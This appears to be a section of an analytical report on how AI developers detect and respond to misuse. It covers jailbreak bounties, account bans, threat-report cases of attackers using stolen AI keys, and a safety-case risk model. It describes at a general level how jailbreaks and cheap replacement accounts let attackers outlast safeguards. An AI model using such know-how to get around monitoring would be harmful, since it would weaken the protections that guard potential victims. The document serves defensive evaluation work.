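Software can sort alerts, but people have to decide what the unusual ones mean. Schneier argued in *The Speed of Security* that firewalls and similar products are only sensors, and that trained people have to watch them around the clock. An alert that arrives on Friday evening and waits until Monday adds more than two days to R.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer responds to suspicious requests. The developer temporarily suspends an account that makes them repeatedly. If they continue, it warns the user and then bans the account. A person reviews the worst cases and reports the user to the authorities. The developer also checks identities so that a banned user can't easily open another account.

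Banning a stolen account punishes the victim. The developer should instead cancel the stolen key (the code that a customer's software uses to log in), tell the owner, and look for other accounts the thief has used.

Outsiders also find jailbreaks, and the developer needs to learn about them before criminals do. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July 2026, it opened a HackerOne programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks. It also said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels 24 hours a day. Anthropic grades reports on its draft severity scale. It promises to start temporary countermeasures against jailbreaks in the most severe class as soon as it confirms their severity, and to notify the government of significant jailbreaks.

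The developer described by Clymer and colleagues goes further and buys jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price drops enough for the attackers it worries about to afford them. Buying a jailbreak takes it out of circulation only if the seller hasn't kept a copy, but the developer at least learns how it works. Before repairing anything, the developer should also search its stored records for earlier uses of the jailbreak, which it can't do under a zero-retention policy.

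The imaginary developer retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. Anthropic's June repair took up to 18 days, but attackers couldn't use the bypass while Fable was offline. Withdrawing a model is a developer's fastest response, but it also disrupts customers the most.

After the repair, testers should try more than the original jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues suggest making many edited versions of it and giving each to a different red-teamer, to see how long the repaired safeguard lasts against each one. Their reason is that an ordinary test may produce too few successful jailbreaks to show how well repairs work. This test would also have shown whether Anthropic's June repair worked against techniques other than the one Amazon reported.

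### What monitoring has caught

The companies' threat reports show that monitoring catches serious attackers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic separately analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators both helped find them.

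OpenAI has disrupted similar activity. Dataconomy, a technology news site, mentions an organised crime network believed to be in Cambodia, a Russian influence operation, and accounts linked to the Chinese government that wanted help designing systems to monitor social media. OpenAI says it looks for patterns of behaviour because a single exchange may reveal little.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Several show how fast attackers work once inside a victim's systems and how long they can keep using a stolen AI key.

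| What the attackers did | How long it took |
|---|---|
| **Went from one stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems** | About 3 hours |
| **Broke into a software company and copied data in bulk** | Hours |
| **Collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations** | About 34 hours |
| **Attacked about 30 AI companies** | About 4 days |
| **Used one victim's AI key to attack others** | About 3 weeks |
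| **Ran a political hacking campaign on stolen AI keys** | A month |

The last two figures are how long attackers used the keys, and detection may have taken less time. Even so, a key that works for three weeks allows well over 100 three-hour break-ins. In these cases the response came too late for the early victims, though it may have protected later ones. The stolen keys also hid the attackers by making their requests appear to come from the rightful owner.

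Access control worked better. The group that attacked the 30 AI companies tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed.

Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos in this period, only on its weaker models. That is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out misuse that went undetected. Fable had also been on public sale for only about two months by the end of August, and criminals were evidently getting what they wanted from cheaper models.

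Like the zero-day counts, all of these reports include only attackers whom somebody caught, and Anthropic selected its cases for being notable or new. Nobody knows the total number of attackers, so the 832 banned accounts can't be converted into a detection rate. A developer can get a better estimate by having red-teamers secretly carry out harmless imitations of long misuse projects and measuring how long its staff take to notice. Nuclear sites run similar exercises in which one team plays the intruders.

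### Deciding whether it is enough

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives developers five steps for judging a set of safeguards:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and who the attackers are.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep the others effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, with outsiders either collecting it or checking it.
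4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and write down why.

The institute doesn't say how much evidence is enough for step 5. Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the institute, show one way to decide, using a safety case. This is a structured argument, with evidence for every claim, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their main claim is that the AI model doesn't raise the expected harm above a threshold the developer set in advance.

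The assumed attacker is a novice with less than $30,000, who must work for more than two weeks to have any chance of causing large-scale harm. Experts write a set of requests that such a person would need to make. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how long each success takes. Banning red-teamers would interrupt the test too often, so the developer tells them when they would have lost an account and adds the time needed to get a new one to the recorded time. A second team measures how long getting a new account takes.

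The results go into a model of yearly risk:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from each success. The integral is the average chance that an attempt succeeds. It combines p(t), the chance of success after t days of work, with f(t), the share of attackers who give up after t days. Safeguards lower the risk by making each step take longer, so that more attackers give up before they succeed.

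In an example with invented numbers, an attacker needs 300 answers from a model and can get ten a day, so the project takes 30 days without safeguards. If the attacker loses an account after every ten answers and needs two days to replace it, 30 bans add 60 days. One attacker in five would persist for 30 days but only one in 50 for 90 days, and half of those who get all the answers succeed. The safeguards therefore cut the chance of success from 10 percent to 1 percent. With five attempts a year, that means one success every 20 years on average, instead of one every two years. Finally, the developer subtracts the risk that would exist without its model to find how much risk the model adds.

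Nearly all of this protection comes from the two days it takes to replace each banned account. If the attacker can buy a replacement in an hour, 30 bans add little more than one day, and the chance of success goes back to almost 10 percent. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a market in stolen AI keys and a criminal group that automated creating verified accounts on other kinds of websites. The time needed to replace an account therefore deserves at least as much testing as the classifiers.

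The developer keeps red-teaming after release and has a month to correct the system once it forecasts that risk will cross an acceptable threshold. To test whether that is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. In their example, the yearly risk took three months to cross the threshold because most attackers still had much of their work left. That leaves two months to spare on average, but an attacker who already had 290 of the 300 answers would need only one more day.

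Clymer and colleagues make clear that the three months came from example settings and that the month was an arbitrary choice. They call their model a toy with highly uncertain inputs and admit that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose cautious values to compensate. Two assumptions look especially weak. The first is that a public jailbreak doesn't lead more people to try misusing the model, but an easy jailbreak could attract people as the Kia and Hyundai videos did. The second is that only novices matter. This requires experts to judge that the model wouldn't add serious risk by any other route, yet state-sponsored groups already use AI models for hacking.

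Even so, the safety case is more useful than a list of test results. A critic can change a number that seems wrong, such as the two days per ban, and calculate how the conclusion changes. The safety case also commits the developer in advance to restricting access if repairs don't work.

### When no response is fast enough

The rule does not protect against harm from a single answer. If one reply completes a dangerous plan, the attacker needs no further access to the model after the first detectable mistake, so even an instant ban is too late. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast harms as an open question. To prevent them, the developer has to rely on blocking the answer, vetting the customer or keeping the knowledge out of the model.

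How late a developer can step in depends on whether the model teaches the attacker or does the work itself. The developer can stop a break-in halfway by cutting off the model that is running it. But if the attacker has been learning from the model, cutting him off doesn't take back the earlier answers, so the developer has to act before the attacker gets the last answer he needs.

The rule fails when detection is slow, even if the harm takes many steps. A daily review can't stop a three-hour break-in, although it may catch the weeks of preparation beforehand or the next attack. Attackers are also getting faster at recovering from detection. In Anthropic's 2026 report, a Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its tools and to rebuild any that were recognised. Blocking one known tool may delay such a group only briefly.

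The rule doesn't apply once a model runs on the attacker's own machine, where the developer can't log requests or suspend accounts. Open models also weaken monitoring on hosted services, because a banned customer can switch to a downloaded model that is only months behind the hosted one.
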